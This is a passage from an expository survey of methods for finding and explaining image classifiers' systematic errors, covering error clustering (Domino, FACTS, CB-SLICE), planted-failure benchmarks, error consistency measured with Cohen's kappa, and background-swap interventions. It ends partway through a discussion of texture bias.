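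To name a cluster, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then compares the result with a fixed list of phrases and returns the one that matches best. For ImageNet, each phrase is "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. In tests on natural images with known clusters, the correct name or a synonym came first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of cluster, and among the top ten in 49% to 57%.

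### Amplifying the correlation first

A classifier trained in the ordinary way may use both the bird and the background, so its scores don't cleanly separate a gull on land from a gull on water. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues) therefore trains a second network that depends more heavily on the spurious attribute, here the background, and clusters the images using that network's scores.

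They do this by strongly penalizing large weights, which restricts the network to simple rules. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, the network will mostly rely on the background. To choose the penalty strength without knowing the groups, they train networks with several penalty strengths and measure how much the probability assigned to the correct label varies within each class. High variation suggests that the network confidently gets one part of the class right and another part wrong, as it would if it relied on the background.

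The effect was large on a version of NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts. An ordinary network's training accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points higher on images that fit the correlation than on images that broke it. With the strong penalty, the gap was 23 points.

The clustering step resembles Domino's but fits a separate mixture model for each class. It combines CLIP embeddings with the amplified network's full set of scores, rather than only the original classifier's predicted label. Most of the benefit comes from the scores. On the same version of NICO++, precision (explained below) was 0.38 with CLIP embeddings alone, 0.58 with scores alone, and 0.62 with both.

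The resulting clusters contain images on which the correlation fails, whether or not the original classifier gets them wrong. Yenamandra and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a large network may classify some unusual images correctly only because it memorised them. But it also makes the clusters weaker evidence of which features the original classifier uses. The strong penalty might make a network rely on blue even if ordinary training would have taught it to recognise lakes.

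### Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

The usual measure is precision at 10. The evaluator takes the ten most typical images from each cluster. For each known group, such as landbirds on water, the evaluator then finds the cluster with the highest share of its ten images in that group. The score is the average of these highest shares over the known groups.

Yenamandra and colleagues report that FACTS and Domino both score 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. FACTS does better only on the three versions of NICO++, where each class has several contexts that break the correlation. On these, FACTS scores between 0.56 and 0.62, and Domino scores between 0.24 and 0.27.

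A perfect score on Waterbirds is less impressive than it sounds, because random clusters would also score well. Half of the waterbirds in the test set are on land, and FACTS allows 36 clusters per class. If these clusters were random sets of ten waterbirds, the best one would contain about eight on land, for a score of roughly 0.8. A stricter version of the measure, which uses more images per cluster, provides better evidence. The precision of FACTS stays fairly stable as the number of images rises from ten to 642, the number of waterbirds on land, whereas a random selection of 642 would score about 0.5.

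Sorting errors by true and predicted label can also work well. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the cells of the confusion matrix matched the known groups better than Domino's clusters did when a spurious correlation caused the errors. The *Just Train Twice* figures given earlier suggest why. About 95% of the landbirds that the classifier labelled as waterbirds were on water, so listing them would almost recover the group without any embedding. This wouldn't work for the other minority group, because only about a quarter of the waterbirds labelled as landbirds were on land.

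Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report much lower scores for Domino. Their own method requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts a set of named concepts, such as the bird's size or the background, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. They also report the share of the whole matched cluster that belongs to the known group:

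| Method and classifier | Waterbirds: top ten | Waterbirds: whole cluster | CelebA: top ten | CelebA: whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (appearance only), ordinary network | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Domino, ordinary network | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Domino, concept bottleneck | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| CB-SLICE, concept bottleneck | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

(The bottleneck figures are for models that learned the concepts and the label together.)

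The two sets of scores for Domino aren't directly comparable. Konforti and colleagues took their Waterbirds validation images from the training set, where the minority groups are much rarer than in the official validation set. On CelebA, their classifier predicted the person's sex instead of hair colour, so the known groups were men with blond hair and women with heavy make-up. They also chose the number of clusters differently.

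The whole-cluster column favours CB-SLICE because CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, while Domino clusters all of them. In the *Just Train Twice* experiment, the minority groups made up 5% of the training images but about 46% of the errors, so a method that starts from the errors has far fewer irrelevant images to remove. Even so, the irrelevant images in Domino's clusters would be a real problem for a person inspecting them. On Waterbirds with an ordinary network, about half of the ten most typical images belonged to the right group, but only 5% of the whole cluster did.

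### Clusters planted by the experimenter

These scores cover only the groups that somebody has annotated. If a method finds an unannotated cluster of small, blurry birds, its score doesn't improve, even if the classifier does fail on them. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* by planting their own clusters.

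Plumb and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares. In each dataset, they chose one to three kinds of picture, such as those with a striped orange square and some text on a grey background, and mislabelled every training image of those kinds. The networks then misclassified almost all pictures of the chosen kinds and almost no others, so the researchers had a complete list of the failures.

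A planted cluster counted as found if the method returned one or more sets that were at least 80% pure and together covered at least 80% of it. Plumb and colleagues then repeated the test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where they lowered both thresholds to 50%:

| Method | Source of the embedding | Planted clusters found, shapes | Planted clusters found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A separately trained network | 43% | 9% |
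| Spotlight | The classifier itself | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier itself, reduced to two dimensions | 88% | 48% |

Even the best method missed about half of the clusters in real photographs, despite the easier criterion. All the methods found fewer clusters when a network had several. One common failure was merging two planted clusters into one. PlaneSpot did this even when the clusters were easy to tell apart by eye on its two-dimensional map, so the error came from its clustering step.

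A high score in this kind of test shows that a method can recover a group of images on which the classifier fails, provided that the failure resembles the planted ones, which natural failures may not. A network trained on striped orange squares that are consistently labelled as not squares has to learn to recognise them, so its features probably separate them unusually well. Milder ways of planting failures were much less reliable. When Plumb and colleagues gave wrong labels to only 30% of the chosen images, the intended failures appeared in 5 of 50 datasets, and when they left the chosen images out of training, the failures never appeared.

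A high score also does not show which property of the images caused the errors. If most of the water backgrounds in Waterbirds are blue, a cluster of landbirds on blue backgrounds would contain almost the same images as the known group "landbirds on water" and get almost the same score.

### The embedding decides which errors look alike

The classifier enters Domino's formula only through its predictions, which determine which images are errors. CLIP determines which errors resemble each other, so the trait a group shares may reflect CLIP more than the classifier.

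Suppose a classifier responds only to blue and therefore labels 60 land scenes "water". Of these, 25 show forests beside rivers, 20 show mountains under a clear sky, and 15 show snowfields in blue shade. CLIP learned from captions, which usually name objects and places, so Domino would probably return separate clusters for rivers, mountains and snow. Each cluster would have a high error rate and look like a failure to understand a particular kind of scene, although the classifier's response to blue caused all the errors.

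The opposite mistake is also possible. If the embedding were a colour histogram, the method would group scenes by colour, and the errors of a classifier that recognised water might end up in a single "blue" cluster.

Plumb and colleagues showed that the choice of embedding can affect Domino's results. When they replaced CLIP with the classifier's own internal features, the share of planted clusters Domino found among the simple shapes rose from 64% to 80%, and the share of its clusters that matched none of the planted ones fell from 7% to 2%. Methods that used the classifier's own features were also less sensitive to whether the planted cluster depended on an object, a texture or a position. Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP works better on photographs, which are closer to its training images.

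Errors can also be grouped using the classifier's own features, which at least come from the network under study. But on natural images, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that these features gave a precision nearly 15 percentage points lower than CLIP's. The gap was much smaller when a spurious correlation caused the errors, perhaps because a network that relies on an attribute has to represent it. Even then, a cluster may form around one of the many features that the classifier may represent but not use.

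#### A cluster captioned "lake"

Suppose Domino groups some land scenes that GIC labelled "water" and names the cluster "lake". The name comes from the difference between the average embedding of these scenes and that of land scenes in general. If the scenes contain blue lakes, that difference will reflect both the lakes and their colour. "Lake" might match it only slightly better than "blue", but Domino would return "lake" alone. Reading further down the ranking would show that "blue" scored almost as high, but not whether GIC responded to the lakes or the colour.

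Domino is also limited by its list of phrases. "Lake" and "blue" are probably both among the 10,000 most frequent words on Wikipedia, but no single word means "a large blue area in the upper half of the picture". If GIC responds to that, Domino has to return some other phrase. It also has to return a phrase for a cluster whose images have nothing in common.

Konforti and colleagues object that such captions come from an outside model with no connection to the classifier's decisions. For one cluster of women whom the classifier had labelled as men, Domino's caption was "man" and another method's was "native". CB-SLICE instead uses the concepts inside the bottleneck model. It first selects those whose values, when changed, most affect the predicted label. It then clusters the errors by their scores on these concepts and names each cluster after the ones that most affect which images belong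 to it.

This can reveal causes that a caption would miss. In one cluster, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds partly because it had wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so size is a strong clue. The background can't have been the only cause, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. But someone who saw the lakes behind the birds in this cluster could easily have blamed only the background.

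Changing a concept's value inside the model tests whether the model uses that value. However, the concept is called "lake" because people labelled the training images that way. If the lakes in those images are mostly blue, the part of the network that predicts "lake" may respond to blue. Someone using CB-SLICE could then correctly find that the "lake" score changes the prediction, even though the score depends on colour. The results also apply only to the bottleneck model, which may have learned different features than an ordinary classifier trained on the same images.

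One can test either kind of name by measuring the error rate on new images of grey lakes and blue skies, or by editing the colour of the scenes and checking whether the prediction changes.

### What people conclude from the clusters

Even a well-formed cluster is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do, with 15 computer science students who had some training or work experience in machine learning.

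The classifier was a ResNet-18 that detected objects in COCO photographs. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the team made four clusters with Domino and four with PlaneSpot, and drew four sets of errors at random. Each student saw 12 of these 60 sets without knowing how they had been made. For each set, the student looked at 20 images, wrote a description of a group on which the classifier seemed to do badly, and ticked the images that fitted the description. Three students saw each set, which gave 180 descriptions.

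To check a description, the team collected up to 40 images that matched it and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. The team could find enough matching images for 136 of the descriptions:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description (of 20) |
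|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's clusters clearly helped. PlaneSpot's may have helped too, but the difference from random errors was too small to be statistically significant. Domino did better than PlaneSpot here, although PlaneSpot had found more clusters in the planted tests. The difference between the two methods here wasn't statistically significant either, but the reversal is a reason not to choose a method by its score on planted clusters alone.

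Students found the clusters from both methods easier to describe than the random errors, but descriptions that fitted more images weren't more likely to be correct. Of the cluster descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all cluster descriptions. The correlation between the number of images a description fitted and the drop in accuracy was only 0.08.

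The methods' preference for errors helps explain this. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method could group the other 10% into a cluster that anyone would describe as "zebras with people", making it look as though the classifier always failed on such photographs. This is the same problem that comes from looking only at errors, but here the most misleading set of errors is selected automatically.

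People also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the clusters, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the clusters, they gave three different descriptions. If one person names a cluster "lake", another might well name it "blue" or "open landscape".

A description that passes the test may still name the wrong cause, because the team checked whether accuracy was low on the group described but not whether the described trait was responsible. A correct description would help someone decide which photographs to collect next, but it wouldn't identify the feature behind the errors.

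### SpuriVerse: from 11,225 errors to 124 correlations

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used language models and human reviewers, instead of a clustering program, to search a much larger set of errors. It studied large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. These models learn from so many images and so much text that nobody can list in advance the correlations they may have picked up.

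The team started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and kept the 11,225 that GPT-4o answered incorrectly. They then narrowed these down:

1. GPT-4o reviewed each error and proposed misleading cues. This left 1,717 candidates.
2. Human reviewers kept 194 of them and corrected the proposed cues where necessary.
3. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene for each question, one with the cue and one without it, and an image generator made ten pictures from each. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
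4. The team kept a question if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the pictures with the cue. This left 124.

In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the question is about the weather. If a model answers "sunny" without the umbrella and "rainy" with it, the umbrella probably influences its answer.

The first step provides only weak evidence about what caused the errors. GPT-4o had to name the top two attributes responsible for an error that the prompt described as "most likely due to spurious correlation". A model given those instructions will tend to find a cue whether or not there was one. Human reviewers rejected almost nine in ten of the candidates, but they too had to judge by looking.

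The generated pictures are a much better test, but a lenient one. With ten pictures of each kind, a 30-point gap is only three pictures. Suppose the cue made no difference and each model had a 60% chance of being right on any picture. One model would show such a gap about 13% of the time and, if the models' results were independent, at least one of three would about a third of the time. Of the 194 candidates, 64% passed, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the list, but some of the 124 correlations may not be real. The image generator also made each picture separately, so the pictures with and without an umbrella may differ in other ways.

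Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original questions, the generated pictures with the cue, and ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
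| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

Every model scored below random guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o's low score was expected because the team selected the questions from its errors. The other models' scores are more informative because they show that the same images often mislead models from different companies. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the models available in late 2026 perform.

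The correlations are mostly about content. GPT-4.5 sorted them into six types, which the team then checked. The most prominent object misled the model in 37% of cases, and an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer did so in 33%, such as ski poles carried by someone walking. In one example, a model judged a person to be wet because they were near a lake. As with Domino's captions, the name of the cue reflects how GPT-4o and the reviewers described the picture. Adding a lake to a generated picture usually adds blue as well.

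Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on some of the generated pictures with misleading cues, and its accuracy on the original questions for correlations left out of the training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. They suggest that it learned to use the whole scene. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, which they take as a sign that models rely on shortcuts for some of their normal performance. The model may also have learned simply to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong in all of those training pictures. That would raise its accuracy on the misleading questions and lower it on the ordinary ones.

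## Comparing the errors of two classifiers

Another way to study a classifier's errors is to compare them with a second system's errors on the same images. Two systems that work the same way should tend to fail on the same images, so if they fail on different ones, they probably work differently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for inferring a similar strategy, because different methods can produce the same output. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort by different methods but always return the same list.

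### Calculating error consistency

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80 of 100 images:

| | Second classifier right | Second classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier right | 70 | 10 |
| First classifier wrong | 10 | 10 |

They are both right or both wrong on 80 images, so the observed agreement, p_obs, is 0.80. Much of that would happen by chance. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement, p_exp, is 0.68. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible, a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

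κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means the two classifiers fail on exactly the same images. A kappa of 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that kappa can be read as the share of responses that one classifier copies from the other. In their model, the second classifier copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. In the example, the second classifier would copy the first on 37.5 images and agree with it by chance on 68% of the other 62.5, which gives 37.5 + 42.5 = 80 agreements.

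### Networks agree with each other more than with people

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet with ten people. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some images were silhouettes and others were line drawings. A third set, called cue-conflict images, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the shape counted as the right answer.

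In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with each other than the people were. The highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and very different depths. Between networks and people, kappa was close to zero on line drawings and cue-conflict images. On the cue-conflict images, it was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with the ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

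Some of that gap comes from the difference in accuracy. If one system is right much more often than the other, they must disagree on many images, so p_obs can't exceed 1 minus the difference between their accuracies. On the cue-conflict images, people were right about 78% of the time and the ResNet-50 18% of the time. Their agreement could be at most about 0.40, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.32, so kappa could not have exceeded about 0.12. The measured 0.068 is low, but it is more than half of that maximum. On line drawings, where people averaged 87% and the networks 23%, the maximum kappa is about 0.08.

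*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low values at least partly to unequal accuracy. In its comparison of networks with monkeys' brains, kappa averaged 0.13 between networks and brains, 0.22 between monkeys, and 0.23 between networks. These averages differ much less than 0.068 and 0.331 do.

Unequal accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Geirhos and colleagues also found one on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people and networks were both about 96% accurate. But only two people took part in that experiment, and 96% accuracy leaves few errors to compare.

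### How many images the measure needs

Kappa depends heavily on a few images when errors are rare. If one classifier makes no errors, kappa is 0 however accurate the other is. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images on which accuracy is around 75%, and never above 90%.

They also recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier. They estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of the same size from the tested images, allowing repeats, and recalculating kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images. For the example with 100 images, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.60, so the true consistency could be anywhere from weak to fairly strong.

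Klein and colleagues applied the method to a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered images. They confirmed the main result, that people are more consistent with each other than networks are with people, but most of the differences between networks were no longer clear. Every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The researchers found the same problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain. One network was clearly first on error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second.

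### Recent comparisons with people

Networks have become much more accurate since 2020, so unequal accuracy is less of an obstacle. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on photographs altered by six unusual kinds of distortion, such as rebuilding the picture from small, unrelated ones. The best model classified 67.5% of the images correctly, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. Kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

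With accuracies of 67.5% and 47.0%, kappa could have been as high as 0.60, so the best model's accuracy alone doesn't force a low value. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have overtaken people by using different strategies, which probably include using background pixels still visible between the distortions. However, only one person saw each image, so these values can't be compared with a kappa between people.

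In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. The average kappa between two people was 0.489, although individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 had a kappa with people below 0.489. The other four, all commercial models, reached it, and Claude Opus 4.6 was highest at 0.589. With only 80 images, this is better evidence that some models match human consistency than that any exceed it.

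A ResNet-50's kappa with people was 0.315 in the same test, far above the 0.068 on cue-conflict images. Athreya and Malladi had fitted its output to other silhouettes, which brought its accuracy to 73.8%, close to the 71.9% for people. A network's kappa with people therefore depends heavily on the images and on how the experimenter obtains the network's answers.

Blurring the test images can make a network's errors more like people's. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) did this with a CLIP network, without retraining it. Its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. They suggest that the blur removes fine detail that people can't see in a fifth of a second. It also lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as the average for people, which would also raise kappa. In either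 case, the network's low kappa on sharp images was partly due to the detail in its input rather than how it used that detail.

#### Images designed to divide two networks

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reported much worse agreement for four adversarially robust networks, which had been trained to resist small image changes designed to alter their predictions. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, adjusting each until two of the networks confidently gave it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

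On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply unrecognisable.

These figures are percentages of matching answers, not kappas, and they depend on how the pictures were made. When two networks give opposite answers and a person has to choose between them, exactly one network agrees with the person, so the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. One network could still have scored high if the others had scored low, and a simulation confirmed that a network with human-like category boundaries would have scored about 86%. But none of the four agreed with people noticeably more often than the others.

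Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of typical agreement. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Why shared errors don't prove shared features

A high kappa is also hard to interpret, because some images are difficult for almost any classifier. Suppose 60 of the 100 images in the first example are so easy that both classifiers always get them right. On the other 40, each classifier is right half the time, independently of the other. Both are then right on 60 + 10 = 70 images and both wrong on 10, the same table that gave a kappa of 0.375. But on the 40 hard images, the only ones where either makes an error, their errors are unrelated and kappa is 0.

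Athreya and Malladi give a formula that makes the role of difficulty explicit. For a model compared with a group of people,

κ = 2 · Cov(m, p) / (1 − p_exp)

where m is 1 if the model gets an image right and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of people who get it right. The covariance is positive whenever the model does better on the images that people find easier. Blurry or partly hidden objects would produce that result even if the model and the people used quite different features. The same problem affects LAION-C, where each distortion has five strengths. If everyone does worse at the highest strength, kappa over the whole set will be positive for that reason alone.

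Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, measured how much this matters on ImageNet. They first trained versions of a ResNet-18 with different settings and compared them with networks of other designs. Kappa was around 0.7 whatever they changed. They then tested 11 very different models and found that 46.0% of the validation images were "trivial", meaning that all the models, or all but one, classified them correctly. Another 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that all the models, or all but one, got them wrong. When they removed both kinds of image, kappa fell sharply and in many cases approached zero.

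The size of that fall calls for some caution, because removing images on which the models agree will tend to lower their agreement. If there were only two models and every image they agreed on were removed, only disagreements would remain. Meding and colleagues point out that with many models, any two could still have agreed on the remaining images. The result is good evidence that networks with a kappa of 0.7 can differ considerably.

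Wrong labels can also make two classifiers' errors agree, because if both correctly recognise a mislabelled object, both count as wrong. Meding and colleagues found that label errors explained only a small share of the impossible images.

Kappa also ignores which wrong label each classifier gave. If one labels an ostrich "crane" and the other labels it "car", kappa counts that as agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) adds a measure called misclassification agreement, which is how often two systems' wrong labels match on the images both get wrong, again corrected for chance. This wouldn't help with land and water, where each image has only one possible wrong label. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a version of error consistency that uses the probabilities the classifiers assign to the labels. That could help even with two labels, because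 it would distinguish a land scene that both classifiers call water with 99% probability from one that they both narrowly get wrong.

### A colour-only reference for land and water

Error consistency could help test whether GIC's errors come from colour. This would mean comparing GIC with a reference classifier whose only input is the amount of each colour in an image (its colour histogram). Scrambling the pixels of a lake image would leave its histogram unchanged, so the reference classifier can't recognise a shoreline, ripples or trees. It would probably misclassify many blue land scenes as water and many green ponds as land, as GIC did in Han and Zou's examples. The comparison would show whether the two classifiers also fail on the same individual scenes.

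The difficulties with kappa suggest how to set up the test:

- **Scenes:** use at least 1,000 land scenes and 1,000 water scenes that neither classifier has seen, with checked labels and no birds in front.
- **Accuracy:** choose scenes difficult enough that each classifier is right about 75% of the time.
- **Separate calculations:** calculate kappa for land and water scenes separately. Otherwise, if both classifiers tend to answer "land", they will share many errors on water scenes for that reason alone.
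- **A second reference:** train another network on greyscale copies of the same photographs. It sees shapes and textures but no hue, and it helps show how much agreement comes from scenes that are hard for any classifier.

In an invented example, each of the three classifiers misclassifies 250 of the 1,000 land scenes. If their errors were independent, any two would both be wrong on about 62 scenes, and p_exp would be 0.625.

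| Pair | Both wrong | p_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC and the colour reference | 160 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| GIC and the greyscale reference | 80 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

This result would suggest that GIC's errors on land scenes depend on colour. The general difficulty of the images would be a poor explanation, since it should also have raised agreement with the greyscale reference. If the two kappas were swapped, the overall mix of colours could not explain most of GIC's errors.

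A low kappa with the colour reference would not rule out colour, because GIC might respond to blue only in the lower half of the picture, which a histogram of the whole picture can't represent. A reference with a separate histogram for each quarter of the image would cover this possibility. A high kappa would also be ambiguous. GIC might recognise water but miss ponds that reflect the surrounding trees, and the colour reference would fail on the same ponds because they are green.

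Reznik and colleagues' method suggests a more informative comparison with the two references, using only scenes that they label differently. GIC would then have to agree with exactly one of them on each scene. Grey seas and meadows under a wide blue sky are likely to be among these scenes. If GIC gave the colour reference's answer on 80% of the scenes tested, shared difficulty could not explain the agreement, because on each scene one of the two references is right.

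## Changing the image to test a suspected cue

Every method so far compares different scenes, which differ in many ways at once. A grey sea differs from a blue lake in colour, but also in its waves, its horizon and the lack of trees around it. If GIC labelled the lake "water" and the sea "land", any of these differences might be the cause.

An intervention changes one property of a single image and leaves the rest alone. Suppose someone turns the blue lake grey and GIC's label changes from "water" to "land". The trees, ripples and shoreline are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the change, and neither can any other trait the edit left alone, even one nobody has thought of. Splitting a list of errors by trait controls only for the traits someone has marked, and the images run out after a few splits.

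### Measuring the effect of an edit

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, applied this idea to Waterbirds by keeping the bird and replacing the background. They measure reliance on a cue as

Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x′)

where x is the original image, x′ is the same image without the cue, c is the class that the classifier predicted for the original, and z_c is its score for that class. A positive Δ means that the cue supported the prediction.

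An edit can change a classifier's confidence without changing its label. Suppose that turning a lake grey lowers GIC's probability of "water" from 95% to 70%. The label is still "water", but the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), fall from 2.94 to 0.85. Someone who counted only changed labels would miss this effect.

A score can also move for reasons unrelated to the cue, so a test needs control edits. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses a set of edits for a version of Waterbirds that includes swapping the background, swapping the bird, and "null edits" that shouldn't matter, such as flipping the picture or cropping it slightly. If a flip often moves the score by 1.5, a drop of 2.1 after a background swap is weak evidence. The null edits also include small changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, which would not be suitable as controls in a test of colour. (The same work confirms the suspected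 cause of the mislabelled landbirds, a script that matched parts of species names.)

Wang and Lu also used their image pairs to intervene inside the network. At one layer at a time, they took the internal state at the positions covered by the background and replaced it with the state from the edited image. They then let the remaining layers run and calculated

W = (z_c(x) − z_c after the replacement) / (z_c(x) − z_c(x′))

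W is 1 if the replacement has the same effect as editing the image and 0 if it has no effect. W stayed high in the earlier layers and then fell sharply, because the background's influence no longer depended on the positions where it had entered. By a late layer, the positions covered by a gull may carry information about the sea behind it, so erasing the background at that layer is a poor substitute for editing the image. GIC uses a still later layer, after the network has reduced the whole image to a single list of numbers.

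### Background swaps on ImageNet

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran the best-known series of background swaps. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 450 test images each. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the nine broad classes:

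| Version | Background | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | From another image of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | From an image of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on backgrounds as the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 6.0 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 points for the other. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can cause errors whatever the new background shows. Mixed-Same controls for this because its images have the same faults but their backgrounds still suit the object. Without this control, comparing the first and last rows gives drops of 19.9 and 20.7 points. The first network's reliance would then look more than three times as large as it is, and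 the difference between the two networks would almost disappear.

When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, in which the background is unrelated to the class, its accuracy on the two pasted versions was nearly identical. This is good evidence that the gap in accuracy between these versions measures how much a network uses the background. They couldn't explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the gap so much. Larger training sets had no noticeable effect on it, and finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points.

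Xiao and colleagues also report that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This figure compares Mixed-Rand with the original photographs, so it includes images that the network got wrong because of the pasting. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class, but this is a worst case over many backgrounds. The single most effective insect background misled a network on 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

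#### Newer swaps with graded backgrounds

Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell on increasingly distant backgrounds in all 35 of their models, by about 9 to 19 points. This range excludes the initial drop from the original photographs to the nearest backgrounds, since pasting may have caused part of it. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position, the particular object and background, and, on a separate sample of 30,000 images, visible seams around the object.

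Contrary to the average trend, accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often in human environments than in nature scenes. A test with only a few backgrounds could therefore get the size or even the direction of the effect wrong.

Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal states of one vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small patches, as it classified 75,000 of the pasted images. In some of the errors, the states of many patches pointed to the object's class, but the final answer was still wrong. The network had represented the object but given it too little weight, and the correct class was among its top five in 98.7% of these cases. A simple rule that sometimes replaced the network's first choice with its second corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, but the team chose the rule's settings using the same images.

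### The dispute over texture

Swapping the background changes the scene's colour, texture and content all at once. The most thorough attempts to separate such cues have focused on objects, as part of a dispute over whether image networks rely mainly on texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested networks on simple edits of images. The networks recognised objects in greyscale about as well as in colour, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. That could mean that the networks needed texture, or only that their training images included no line drawings. To distinguish these explanations, they made the cue-conflict images that later studies of error consistency also used.

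They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 categories. All four networks in the experiment classified every one of these photographs correctly. A style-transfer program then redrew the objects with the textures to produce 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category, and the networks classified the same images. The results count only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

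| | Answered with the shape | Answered with the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
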